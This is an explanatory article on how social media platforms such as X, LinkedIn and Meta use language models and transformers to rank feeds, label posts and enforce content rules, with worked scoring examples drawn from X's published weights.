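# Language models as rankers and moderators of social media content

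## How feeds are ranked and moderated, and where language models enter

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok and Reddit receive far more posts than any person could read, so software selects posts for each user and puts them in order, a process called feed ranking. Content moderation means checking posts against the platform's rules and removing, labelling or restricting those that break them. The platforms built both on statistical models, keyword lists and large teams of human reviewers. Language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, can read, classify and write language, and they are now taking over parts of both ranking and moderation. X built its own language model, Grok, into its feed software in 2025, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began moving rule enforcement to newer AI systems in 2026.

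### From publication to the feed

When a user uploads a photograph with a sarcastic caption, the platform checks it at once. Meta, for example, runs new posts on Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and Threads through software that looks for breaches of its rules (Meta, 2024). People post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram (Meta, *How technology detects violations*, 2023), too many for any team of reviewers to do this first check.

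The simplest checks look for known words or images. A keyword filter catches listed words, and hash matching compares a short fingerprint computed from a file with the fingerprints of banned images. These tools work poorly when a small change alters the meaning. Meta (2022) gives the example of an image of a false health headline. A screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar across the top should be treated the same as the original, but a nearly identical image should stay up if two changed words make the headline true. People see the difference easily, but it is hard to build software that catches the false versions without also catching the true one.

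For posts that match nothing on file, platforms trained classifiers, which are models that learn from thousands of human decisions to recognise a fixed category, such as hate speech or nudity, and return a probability. At Meta, a separate enforcement system uses that prediction to delete the post, send it to a human reviewer, or demote it, which means showing it to fewer people without removing it (users often call this shadowbanning). King and Gotimer (2020), in *How We Review Content*, wrote that Facebook's software may remove a post when a breach is nearly certain and queues less certain cases for people.

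The photograph passes and becomes a candidate, a post that the system has fetched and may show to a given user. In 2023, Twitter, since renamed X, described how it ranked candidates. Users posted roughly 500 million tweets a day. Each time someone opened the "For You" feed, the system fetched about 1,500 candidates, some from accounts the person followed and some from other accounts. A neural network with about 48 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) then estimated ten probabilities for each candidate, such as the chance that this person would like it or reply to it. These estimates are called engagement predictions. The system combined them into one score, sorted the candidates by it, applied filters, and then added advertisements. This process ran about five billion times a day and took under 1.5 seconds on average.

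Much of the ranking did not depend on reading the posts. To find tweets from accounts a user didn't follow, Twitter sorted users into about 145,000 communities and placed each tweet according to which communities' members liked it, so a joke and a news report liked by the same people would be placed together. Moderation came in again at the end of ranking, through what X calls visibility filters, which remove posts, label them or rank them lower. X lists legal compliance, user trust and protecting revenue among the reasons for these filters.

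A viewer may then report the photograph. In Facebook's early years, posts reached reviewers through user reports. Meta's software now orders the review queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is that the post breaks a rule. Software also settles some reports by itself, so a report does not guarantee that a person will look at the post. Meta has said that over 15,000 people review content for Facebook and Instagram worldwide, and it has relied on outside vendors for part of the work, as TechCrunch's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems* reported. Reviewers can pass hard cases to specialists. For example, Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) notes that a racial slur may be an attack in one post and self-empowerment in another.

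Most frontline reviewers have little freedom of judgement. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) explain in *CoPE*, a paper on a small moderation model, that platforms write black-and-white rules for these staff so that hundreds or thousands of people reach the same verdict and classifiers can learn from consistent labels. These classifiers are rigid because they cover only the categories in their training data, so a changed rule requires new human labels and a retrained model. Platforms often keep a separate model for each rule. Chakrabarti and Willner work for the company that released the new model and have an interest in stressing the faults of the old tools, but Meta also says that it retrains both software and reviewers when its policies change, and that the process is gradual.

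### What a place in the order is worth

*The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a post's position in a feed affects whether people choose it. The study involved 585 American users of Reddit, a site made up of topical forums, and used the site's popular feed, which shows everyone the same ranked list. The researchers could not rearrange the live feed, so they captured it in July 2025, ten posts at a time, and made screenshots in which each post appeared in all ten positions while its neighbours stayed largely the same. Some participants saw the counts of upvotes and comments, and others saw the same posts without them.

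Each participant had two minutes to choose, from a set of ten posts, one to three they would like to read more about. They then rated six of the ten for relevance, trustworthiness and quality, and repeated the exercise with two more sets of ten.

Participants chose the top post 628 times. Posts in positions six to ten averaged 411 choices each, about a third fewer. In a statistical model that also accounted for the particular post and the participant's interests, being at the top rather than in the lower half of the list multiplied a post's odds of selection by about 1.7. A participant's interest in the post's topic multiplied them by about 1.4. Only 27 participants, or 4.6 per cent, said position had guided their choices, while 94 per cent named the content.

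Position had no detectable effect on how people rated the posts' relevance, trustworthiness and quality, and showing the upvote and comment counts made no clear difference to either choices or ratings. The evidence is therefore about attention, and it comes from only fifty posts, seventeen of them political, shown as still images to people who had to pick at least one. The researchers suspect that ten positions may be too few to move opinions.

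Real feeds are much longer. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, recorded the top 100 places of the live Reddit feed every two minutes for eleven months and analysed 10,000 of the posts. The rate of new comments fell fairly steadily from second place to about eightieth, then dropped steeply. Recent comments and votes also predicted that a post would climb, so these data can't show whether higher places attract comments or comments lift posts. The experiment showed that position by itself draws attention. If the resulting activity also helps keep a post high in the feed, a small early advantage can grow.

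In an experiment on X summarised by Nature Asia (2026), Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed showed more conservative and activist posts and demoted traditional news outlets. They concluded that such a feed can shape political attitudes, and that the effect persists after users return to a chronological feed.

### Four jobs that people confuse

Language models, or the architecture behind them, do four different jobs on these platforms. Three involve judging what a post says, while the fourth, predicting engagement, does not. News reports and users often speak of "AI" or "Grok" deciding what spreads, as though one program did all four jobs.

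Transformers, the neural networks behind language models, can also learn from sequences other than text, such as a user's past likes, replies and shares. X (2026) ranks its main feed with a transformer adapted from Grok's published code. The model takes in the viewer's history and the candidate posts, and estimates the probability of fifteen actions, including a like, a reply and a block. Twitter's network did the same job in 2023. The model does not assess whether a post is true, well made or within the rules. An abusive post that a viewer is likely to answer can score well, unless the model also predicts that the viewer will block or report its author, which lowers the score.

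Much of the confusion between X's ranker and the Grok language model comes from their shared name. PPC Land, a marketing news site, quoted a description of the ranker as powered by the "Grok AI language model". The German media research institute Leibniz-HBI called Grok's role in ranking unclear in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, and thought it likely that X uses a specialised model instead of the published one. Language models and recommendation systems may also become harder to distinguish in practice. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that the company is working on merging the two, a remark quoted in Bekavac and Mayer's (2026) audit of X's code. A merged model could read a post and predict a reply in a single step.

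Content labelling means reading a post and attaching machine-readable tags, such as a topic, a quality score or "spam", that later steps can act on. Bekavac and Mayer examined the code that X released in September 2025 and found that Grok could attach 13 annotations to each post, including gore, spam, low quality and political inclination. Some of these go to filters and some to the ranking model, so judgements about content can enter a system that otherwise predicts behaviour. The published code leaves the feature off by default, and outsiders cannot see the setting that X uses in production. X's 2026 code puts content labelling in a separate service from the ranker.

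Language models can help reorder a feed to match what someone wants it to contain. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads each post and identifies which of 19 basic human values it expresses, using a list from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Users set weights that amplify or dampen each value, and the system ranks posts by a score calculated from each post's values and the user's weights. A user who asks for more posts about caring and fewer about achievement gets a different feed even if their clicking habits stay the same.

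Enforcing written rules is the language-model job most like a human reviewer's. The model receives a post and a policy prompt, which is a written content rule given as an instruction, and judges whether the post breaks the rule. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE to do this. When the rule changes, a platform can edit the prompt without retraining the model. The precise codes that platforms once wrote for human reviewers are a natural starting point for these prompts. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people will still write the policies and make the most complex decisions as newer systems take on more of the enforcement work.

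The change from older classifiers to newer language models was less abrupt than it sounds. Bekavac and Mayer note that Twitter's 2023 abuse classifier already used BERT, an earlier and smaller kind of language model. It sorted posts under eight fixed labels and could not apply a new rule from a written description.

Platforms also cannot run the largest available model on every post. Chakrabarti and colleagues estimate that a call to a frontier model often costs several cents or so, while platforms make billions of decisions a day. They add that if a model takes longer than 100 milliseconds, a platform must either check posts after publication or keep users waiting. Keyword lists, matching and small classifiers remain useful for the first pass.

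### Counting the mistakes

Studies of such systems often use three measures, and an invented example shows how they differ. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts break a rule, and a model flags 150 posts, 80 of which break it.

- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really break the rule: 80 of 150, or 53 per cent.
- Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the model flags: 80 of 100, or 80 per cent.
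- The false positive rate is the share of permitted posts that the model wrongly flags: 70 of 9,900, or 0.7 per cent.

Nearly half of the flags are wrong, even though the false positive rate is only 0.7 per cent, because permitted posts far outnumber prohibited ones. On a platform with a billion posts a day in the same proportions, that rate would produce about seven million wrong flags daily.

A platform can require the model to be more certain before it acts on a post. Suppose the model now flags only 60 posts, 54 of them correctly. Precision rises to 90 per cent, and recall falls to 54 per cent. Meta described the same dilemma in its example of the altered headline, saying that overly aggressive software removes millions of permitted posts, while overly lax software misses copies of banned ones.

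Platforms often publish moderation figures that measure neither precision nor recall. Meta reports that, for most categories of violation, its technology finds more than 90 per cent of the content it acts on before anyone reports it. This figure excludes rule-breaking posts that nobody found, and it counts posts that Meta removed by mistake as successes. A platform could also raise the figure by acting on fewer user reports.

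Measuring precision and recall also requires someone to decide which posts really break the rule. For labelling and enforcement, this is usually a group of human raters, who may disagree. Engagement prediction needs no raters, because the viewer either replies or does not. This constant supply of data is probably one reason platforms could automate ranking much more fully than rule enforcement.

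## Predicting engagement with a transformer: how X and LinkedIn rank posts

X offers the most detailed public view of how a large platform predicts engagement. It released code for its "For You" feed in 2023 and 2025 and several times in 2026. In August 2026 it also published the numbers it uses to turn predictions into a ranking score, so outsiders can calculate a score by hand. LinkedIn has described a different design, in which a language model reads members' profiles and posts to choose which posts to rank, and has reported the results of a live test.

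### From Twitter's ranker to Phoenix

Twitter's 2023 system multiplied each predicted probability by a fixed weight and added up the results. The weights strongly favoured conversation. Bekavac and Mayer cite an analysis by Sol Messing, who found in a companion repository that replies had 27 times the weight of likes, and replies that drew a reaction from the post's author had 150 times. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a hobbyist's guide to the code, gives the weights as 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that drew a reaction from the author. The code also multiplied the scores of people who paid for a blue checkmark by four for viewers who followed them and by two for everyone else.

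By the September 2025 release, the explicit boosts for paying users were either gone or in code that no longer ran, although the checkmark was still an input to the ranking model. Bekavac and Mayer found two rankers in that release, the default Navi and a newer one called Phoenix, which was switched off in the code.

In October 2025 Elon Musk, who owns X, announced a plan to have Grok read every post and match posts with users. The code that X published in January 2026 only partly follows that plan. Phoenix now ranks the feed, but it still predicts engagement and takes only its transformer design from Grok. X wrote that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature", meaning signals that programmers define in advance, such as an author's reputation score. A separate service called Grox, which X added to the public code in May, reads the posts.

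The January code contained neither the weights nor a trained model, as PPC Land noted, so it was hard to learn from it what X rewards. The May release added a miniature trained version of Phoenix that outsiders could run. The much fuller release of 13 August included the weights X uses in production and the code that trains and runs Phoenix, according to Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab.

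### Finding a few thousand posts

When someone opens the feed, X loads the list of accounts they follow and a record of their recent actions, then collects candidate posts from several sources at once. A component called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those by followed accounts in under a millisecond.

Finding good posts by strangers is harder because there are millions to choose from. Phoenix does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a viewer or a post. One neural network turns the viewer's details and past actions into an embedding, and a second turns each post into one. Training adjusts both networks so that a viewer's embedding is close to those of posts they are likely to engage with. The system compares a viewer with a post by taking the dot product of their embeddings, which means multiplying the lists number by number and adding the products.

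Suppose each list had only two numbers and the viewer's was (0.8, 0.1). A post at (0.9, 0.2) would score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and a post at (0.1, 0.9) would score 0.17, so Phoenix would fetch the first. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same and fast enough to run over a very large pool of posts. This step is called retrieval.

According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walk-through of the August code, the viewer's embedding combines a lasting representation of that user with their recent behaviour. A week of watching cooking videos should therefore change which posts Phoenix fetches, but it doesn't erase what the system learned before.

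Filters then remove duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts and posts containing muted words. Antipov also reports a 48-hour limit on a post's age. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found separate age limits for different sources and describes a single 48-hour rule as too broad. A few thousand candidates remain for scoring.

### What the transformer predicts

A transformer processes a sequence using a mechanism called attention, which calculates how relevant the other items are to each item and draws information from them in proportion to that relevance. The items are pieces of text in a chatbot, while in Phoenix they include the viewer's past actions and the candidate posts. If a viewer often replies to one football journalist, attention can give those replies a lot of weight when the model estimates how likely the viewer is to reply to that journalist's newest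 post.

X restricts this mechanism so that candidate posts can attend to the information about the viewer but not to one another. A post therefore gets the same score whichever other posts the model processes alongside it, which lets X store and reuse the scores. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the system keeps up to 750 scored candidates for three minutes and reuses them if at least 500 are still available, which is why refreshing the feed quickly often brings back much the same posts. However, the ranker can't detect that five candidates all tell the same joke, so X deals with repetition in a later step.

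By the August release, the fifteen predictions per candidate had grown to about sixty, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, and they included quantities such as the number of seconds a viewer will spend on the post. The ranking score is a weighted sum:

Score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

The formula contains only predicted reactions, so a post's quality can affect its score only by changing the reactions the model predicts. For example, if viewers tend to mark poor posts as uninteresting, the model can learn to predict that reaction.

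### The weights X published

Antipov lists the August weights. *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) gives the same values in a table taken from X's configuration file. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026), a trade-press summary of Business Insider's reporting, gives matching rounded figures for the main positive actions.

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
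|---|---|
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Share through X's own share function | 2 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 |
| Open an external link | 0.2 |
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Visit the author's profile | 0 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
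| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

According to a comment in the code, the weights in the table reflect both how much X wants each action and how often it happens. A copied link therefore has forty times the weight of a like, but X doesn't necessarily value it forty times as much. Few people copy links, so the predicted probability is usually tiny, and a small weight would leave it with almost no influence on the score. We can't tell from the table alone how much each factor contributes to a weight. This also complicates comparisons with 2023. The weight of a reply fell from 13.5 to 5 while that of a like stayed at 0.5, but the old and new models may predict replies at different rates.

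X has kept adjusting its ranking weights. By early December 2026, the penalty for "not interested" had grown in four steps from −43.2 to −55.72, and the weight of a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708. Because the weight of a like grew by a larger proportion, the penalty fell from about 86 times that weight to about 79 times.

Viewing time may matter more than its small weight suggests. If the model expects someone to spend ten seconds on a post, and the score uses raw seconds, viewing time adds 0.04 to the score, as much as a like that the model considers 8 per cent likely. In October 2026 Musk described new retrieval and ranking models that should better predict how long people view posts and which posts they read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) noted that X had not explained the rollout or how much these predictions would count relative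 to other signals.

### Working out a score

In the following example, the probabilities that Phoenix predicts for one viewer and one post are invented, and the weights are those of August 2026.

| Action | Probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.05 | 0.5 | +0.02500 |
| Reply | 0.01 | 5 | +0.05000 |
| Repost | 0.005 | 1 | +0.00500 |
| "Not interested" | 0.0005 | −43.2 | −0.02160 |
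| Report | 0.00002 | −234 | −0.00468 |
| **Score** | | | **0.0537** |

If the viewer doesn't follow the author, X multiplies the score by 0.75, which gives 0.0403. A real score would also include the actions beyond these five.

The reply adds twice as much to the post's score as the like, even though the viewer is five times as likely to like the post. The chance of a "not interested" response lowers the score more than four times as much as the chance of a report, because the model estimates that a "not interested" response is 25 times as likely.

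Suppose a second post insults part of its audience, and this viewer is less likely to like it (0.02) but three times as likely to reply (0.03), perhaps to argue. The chance of a repost stays the same, while the chance of "not interested" rises to 0.002 and of a report to 0.0001. The penalties grow from about 0.026 to 0.110, but the reply term adds 0.15. The score is 0.0552, so the insult ranks slightly above the first post. It would rank below if a mute or a report were somewhat more likely. How often this happens in the real feed depends on the model's predictions, but the formula gives angry and friendly replies the same weight.

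### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

Dividing 234 by 0.5 gives 468, and within hours of the August release people drew dramatic conclusions from the size of the penalty. In *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, a thread posted on X the same day, Malk warned, "One report can destroy your entire post." Even careful summaries encouraged the mistaken idea that X adds points each time somebody replies. Hutchinson, for instance, described replies and quotes as worth around five points "per action".

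The formula uses the probability that one particular viewer will like or report the post, not the number of likes or reports. In the worked example, the report term subtracts 0.00468, less than a fifth of what the like term adds. Doubling the chance of a report would lower the score from 0.0537 to 0.0490. For the report term to cancel the like term, the predicted chance of a report would have to be about 1 in 9,400, more than five times the assumed figure.

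X added an explanation to the code on 14 August. According to Antipov, X's developers wrote that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. For an average post, the report term therefore subtracts less than 47 per cent of what the like term adds. The figure of 468 applies only when a viewer is as likely to report a post as to like it, which practically never happens. It is also out of date, because a higher weight for likes has reduced the ratio to about 330.

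An actual report can still affect ranking because the model learns from what users do. According to X's code comments, a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who reacted. It also counts for ranking only if the post appeared in that person's home feed. Members of a group chat who open a link and report the post together should therefore have little effect on its ranking. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions, however, that coordinated reports could influence moderation and other systems outside this formula.

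After the 2023 release, some people made a similar mistake, taking scoring settings from Twitter's search software for the rules of the home feed. Messing corrected them in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, published by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University.

### What happens after the sum

X's ranking also depends on rules beyond the weighted sum. If a post's penalties outweigh its positive terms, X compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero, so that it ranks below every post with a positive balance. X also gives newcomers some exposure. Under the August settings, the system could lift one post at a time by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, if the post had fewer than 1,000 views. Such a post has few reactions for the model to learn from and might never get more without help.

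Each further post by the same author keeps a smaller share of its score. The first keeps its full score, the second 62.5 per cent, the third about 44 per cent and the fourth about 34 per cent, and the share approaches 25 per cent but never falls below it. If the post in the example were the third by its author, its score would drop from 0.0537 to 0.0235. Foreground Digital points out that this penalty applies only when the posts compete in the same batch, so an author who spreads them over the day may avoid it.

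X then applies the 0.75 multiplier to posts by authors the viewer doesn't follow and to replies and reposts from followed accounts. Only original posts from followed accounts keep their full score. Finally, a diversity step reorders roughly the top 150 posts, balancing each post's score against its similarity to other selected posts. This step can reduce repetition, such as five versions of the same joke.

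Relationships between users can change a score far more than any of these discounts. If two people follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20. In the worked example, that alone would raise the score from 0.0537 to 0.2037. The bonus depends on the predicted reply, so a post gains little if the viewer is unlikely to reply to it. *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) reports that X made a related change to comment sections in July 2026, giving more visibility to replies from people who follow each other.

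The system selects 50 posts, runs visibility checks that rely partly on labels Grok assigns, and then shows 35. The spare posts replace any that fail. The order may still change, because the software that inserts advertisements can move ordinary posts so that each advertisement sits beside suitable content.

X says that it removed hand-engineered features, and that seems to be true of the model's inputs. But people at X still choose the weights applied to the transformer's predictions of what a viewer will do, as well as the discount for strangers, the bonus for friends and the threshold for newcomers.

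### LinkedIn's language model for finding posts

LinkedIn started with a trained language model and taught it to match people with posts, whereas X borrowed only the architecture of one and trained it on behaviour. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) describes how LinkedIn used a three-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 to choose suggested posts from outside a member's network. The system reduces hundreds of millions of posts to one or two thousand, which a separate model then ranks. It replaced several older retrieval methods, each with its own index, that were costly to maintain.

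LinkedIn writes a text prompt for each member, containing their headline, industry, skills, job history and the posts they have previously engaged with. Another prompt describes each post, including its text, its author's name and job, its format and its popularity. The same language model processes both prompts. The system averages the model's internal representations of the words in each prompt to produce an embedding of 3,072 numbers, rather than having the model generate an answer. The system then retrieves the posts whose embeddings point in the direction closest to the member's.

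LinkedIn trained the model on five million pairs of members and posts. A pair counted as positive if the member had reacted, commented, reposted or spent a long time on the post. For each positive pair, training pushed the member's embedding towards that post and away from others, using this loss:

Loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the member and the post they engaged with, each s⁻ is the similarity to a post they did not engage with, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates the two. The loss falls as s⁺ rises relative to the s⁻ values. Some of the negative examples were posts the member had seen and ignored, which are harder to tell apart from the positive ones than random posts. Adding two of them per member improved results by 3.6 per cent.

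To test the model offline, the researchers measured how much its top ten posts overlapped with those chosen by LinkedIn's existing ranking model. They call this measure recall, although recall in moderation is usually measured against human judgements. Random selection scored 0.07, Llama without extra training scored 0.24 and the trained version scored 0.42. The untrained model's score suggests that ordinary language ability helps to match people with posts. But the test measures agreement with a ranker that LinkedIn built to predict engagement, so a higher score is not evidence that the posts are better in any other sense.

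The language model had difficulty using popularity. When the prompts contained raw counts, such as tens of thousands of views, the similarity scores had almost no correlation with popularity (−0.004). The researchers then expressed popularity as a percentage from 1 to 100 and cut each post to its first 60 tokens, or word pieces. The correlation rose to 0.116, and recall rose from 0.158 to 0.184 on a smaller dataset. Because they made both changes together, it is unclear how much each one helped. The higher correlation shows that a system that reads text can still favour posts that are already popular, which LinkedIn wanted because its ranking model also relies on popularity.

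Running a language model on every combination of member and post would take far too much computation, so LinkedIn calculates embeddings, which are lists of numbers, in advance. The model processes a new post once, within a minute of publication, and updates the embedding within 30 minutes of new activity. When a member opens the feed, the system only has to compare stored embeddings, which takes less than 50 milliseconds. LinkedIn used 48 high-end Nvidia processors to produce the embeddings and another 24 to store and search them, a modest number for a service that handles tens of thousands of requests a second.

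The company then ran an A/B test in which some members got posts from the new retrieval system and others from the old one, with the same ranking stages after both. The number of members who reacted, commented or otherwise engaged on a given day was 0.2 per cent higher with the new system (p = 0.005), and revenue was 0.8 per cent higher (p = 0.03). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the new system had no effect.

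Members with few connections accounted for most of the gain. In this group, daily engagement rose by 1.17 per cent (p < 0.0001), revenue by 3.29 per cent (p = 0.03) and daily active users by 0.23 per cent (p = 0.05). The researchers explain that these members depend more on suggestions because their networks supply fewer posts. The design may also help, since a language model can read a new member's job title and skills even when the member has no history of clicks.

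These are LinkedIn's own figures, and the paper gives neither the number of members in the test nor its length. The result for engagement among less connected members is strong, but the p-values for revenue and the rise in daily users are closer to the usual cut-off of 0.05. The researchers report several measures without describing any correction for multiple comparisons, and they did not ask members whether the new suggestions were more useful. The evidence shows that using a language model to choose candidate posts can increase engagement by a small percentage, which is worth a great deal of money on a platform of this size.

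### Meta's plan to merge the two kinds of model

Meta intends to go further. Bekavac and Mayer quote Zuckerberg as saying, on the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, that merged language and recommendation models would serve Facebook, Instagram, Threads and the company's advertising system. The same kind of model could then choose both the posts people see and the advertisements between them.

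Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a page last updated in June 2026, describes a more conventional arrangement in which several machine learning models work together to select and rank suggested posts. According to the page, these models and the signals they use change frequently.

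## Labelling posts for quality, spam and engagement bait

Phoenix ranks posts on X without processing their content, while a separate service, Grox, sends posts to language models and stores the outputs as content labels. In its May 2026 release, X named three of Grox's tasks: detecting spam, sorting posts into categories and enforcing platform policy. Most of what else outsiders know about Grox comes from people who have read the code, some of whom also offer tools for gaining followers.

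### What Grox records about a post

In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, Aras lists the fields that Grox fills in. They include a quality score, a short description, tags, topic categories, a score for content related to minors, a note on whether Grok can edit the post's image, and a "slop" score. "Slop" is slang for low-effort content, usually mass-produced with AI. The fields come from a file named "banger initial screen". "Banger" is slang for a hit, so the check may have begun as a search for posts worth promoting.

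Jason Zhu reports in YouMind's *I Ran X's Open-Source Algorithm and Found 7 Variables Creators Can Control* that Grox scores posts from 0 to 1 for quality and from 1 to 3 for slop. Grox also sets seven yes-or-no tags for categories such as adult content, violence and hate speech.

Analysts disagree about which posts get this treatment. Zhu writes that Grox processes every new post. *x-algo*, a teardown of the May code that comes with a toolkit for growing an account, reports that some posts aren't scored until they attract some attention. Waiting would save a lot of computation, but Zhu and *x-algo* may be describing different checks.

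The effect of the quality score is uncertain. Zhu calls 0.4 "the invisible line of life and death" for a post, but that threshold only shows where Grox divides posts into two groups, not whether the feed treats them differently. X's published ranking formula has no term for quality or slop, and Aras found that the May release does not reveal how the live system uses all of these fields.

Topic labels probably help X find posts. The May code loads the topics a viewer follows and has a source of candidate posts organised by topic, but it doesn't show how many posts in a feed come from that source. Grox's output also affects brand safety, a rating of whether advertisers would accept a post beside their ads. According to *x-algo*, an unscored post counts as a medium risk, and a Grok score can allow it full distribution. X's notes mention brand safety only for ad placement, so the rating may affect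 a post's reach less than *x-algo* suggests.

Safety labels have the clearest effect. After ranking, a filter removes posts with labels such as spam, violence or gore. By December 2026 the code also kept any post labelled as insulting people out of the For You feeds of people who don't follow the author. In the earlier worked example, an insulting post narrowly outranked a friendlier one because the model expected it to get more replies. If Grox recognised the insult, only the author's followers could see that post in their For You feeds. An account gets a label for adult content if Grox flags three of its latest five posts.

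*What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, reports that X replaced several severity cut-offs with the placeholder 9.99, so outsiders can see that a rule exists but not how severe a post must be to trigger it. X also withheld the prompts that define quality, slop and spam for the models.

### Scoring replies from 0 to 3

Grox has a separate scorer for replies. Aras notes that it reads the surrounding conversation as well as the reply and returns 0, 1, 2 or 3. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled* gives the most detailed account of what happens to a reply that scores 0. In it, the analyst Clayton Bax works through the 13 August 2026 version of the code.

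A reply goes to this scorer only if the person who started the thread, or the person being answered, has more than 15,000 followers. The code specifies a small Grok 4 model, with a fast Grok 4.1 model as a fallback. When the model returns a zero, the software records a reply ranking score of 0.0 and adds the label RiskyHighVizReply, apparently meaning a risky reply in a highly visible place. The label can limit how widely X shows the reply.

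This reply ranking score is separate from the ranking score that X calculates from Phoenix's predictions. Its name suggests it helps order the replies beneath a post, but Aras could not tell from the code where it appears in the product, so it is unclear how much better a reply does with a 3 than with a 1.

When X stores the model's reasoning with the score, it keeps only the last 500 characters, so an explanation drawn from that record could begin mid-sentence.

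### How the coordinated-spam check works

Another part of Grox looks for accounts that work together to fill a conversation with spam. Suppose a shop with 8,000 followers posts an announcement and a customer replies. Two accounts then answer the customer, one after the other, with near-identical praise for an investment scheme. When the second of these replies arrives, the software takes the following steps, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence:

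1. A filter decides whether to examine the reply at all. The shop has enough followers, and the reply is at least two levels below the announcement, so it goes forward.
2. The software numbers the posts in the thread, starting with zero for the announcement, and gives them to a language model. The prompt tells the model never to flag post zero. The model returns the numbers of the posts it suspects, in this case 2 and 3.
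3. Ordinary program code checks whether the newest reply is among the suspects. If it isn't, the code discards the whole result.
4. The code checks whether the shop had already replied to the newest reply's author earlier in the thread. If so, it also discards the result.
5. The code checks that the model flagged at least two posts. A single suspect is not enough.
6. If the result passes every check, the software gives each flagged post a reply ranking score of 0.0 and adds the RiskyHighVizReply label.

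In the example, both investment replies lose their ranking score. Both would have kept it if the model had flagged only the newest one, or if the shop had replied to that account earlier to ask what it was selling.

The public code refers to Gemma, a family of models that Google publishes for others to run, so the model in the second step may not be Grok, despite the service's name. Onyx Digital Intelligence could not establish which version X uses or whether the public code matches the live system.

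The label can also include a list of countries, a list of viewers, an expiry date and a link to an experiment. X could therefore limit a reply's visibility in one country but not in another, though the code does not show whether it uses these options for reply spam.

### Exempt accounts and conversations

The filter in the first step excludes several kinds of reply from the coordinated-spam check:

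- Replies in threads started by an account with fewer than 1,000 followers. The code gives the reason as "low blast radius".
- Direct replies to the original post, because the thread is only one level deep.
- Replies by accounts with a high internal reputation, which the code calls "high page rank".
- Replies by accounts with a grey badge, which X gives to governments, officials and multilateral organisations.
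- Replies by Grok and by another account called Gork.

Onyx Digital Intelligence's *X's Reply-spam it's limited, you deserve to know why* (2026) infers from the reputation flag's name that it descends from Tweepcred, a score from 0 to 100 in Twitter's 2023 code. Tweepcred used PageRank, which rates an account more highly when other highly rated accounts are connected to it.

The follower threshold makes sense as a way to save computation, since spam under a popular post reaches more people. But this check doesn't help someone with 900 followers, however many fraudulent replies collect under their posts. Small accounts may still have other defences. Bax's longer analysis found a second spam path in the same file for conversations in which neither account has more than 15,000 followers, and X's May code contains a classifier for spam from accounts with few followers. Onyx Digital Intelligence's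 *Excluded to reduce gameability* therefore goes too far in concluding that reply spam under small accounts "is not policed by this system at all", if "this system" means all of Grox.

Government and high-reputation accounts are exempt from the label, but the 0-to-3 reply scorer does not filter them out before scoring. If a minister's reply in a large thread scores zero, the software skips the label but still records the zero. The same can happen in the coordinated-spam check when the model flags an earlier reply from an exempt account.

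An exempt account can therefore lose visibility without receiving a label. X released a tool for checking one's own restrictions on the same day as the code, but the tool displays labels, so it may show such an account nothing. X's software counts how often it skips a label because an account is exempt, but Onyx Digital Intelligence found no published figure.

### "LLM slop" and other labels for replies

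By late 2026 X had also added automatic reply labels that last 30 days. "Fast reply spam" is for replies that appear seconds after a stranger's post, "LLM slop" is for AI-written replies to large accounts, and another label covers gibberish. X does not apply these labels to replies from large accounts.

X soon added exceptions. From 24 November, it stopped labelling a reply if the post it answered mentioned the replier by username. In early December, X extended the exception to people answering someone who had replied to them. A week earlier, a test in X's code had checked that such replies were still labelled. The reversal suggests that X was labelling ordinary conversations, or was likely to. Someone who answers a friend within seconds can look much like a bot to software that considers only timing.

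In July 2026, X also posted live updates for 24 hours on its campaign against chatbot spam, according to Montti (2026) in *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*.

In November 2026, X began testing automatic tags for posts that may be AI-generated, according to *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026). Such a tag doesn't show whether a post is slop, since a careful AI illustration could deserve one and a person can type a worthless reply by hand.

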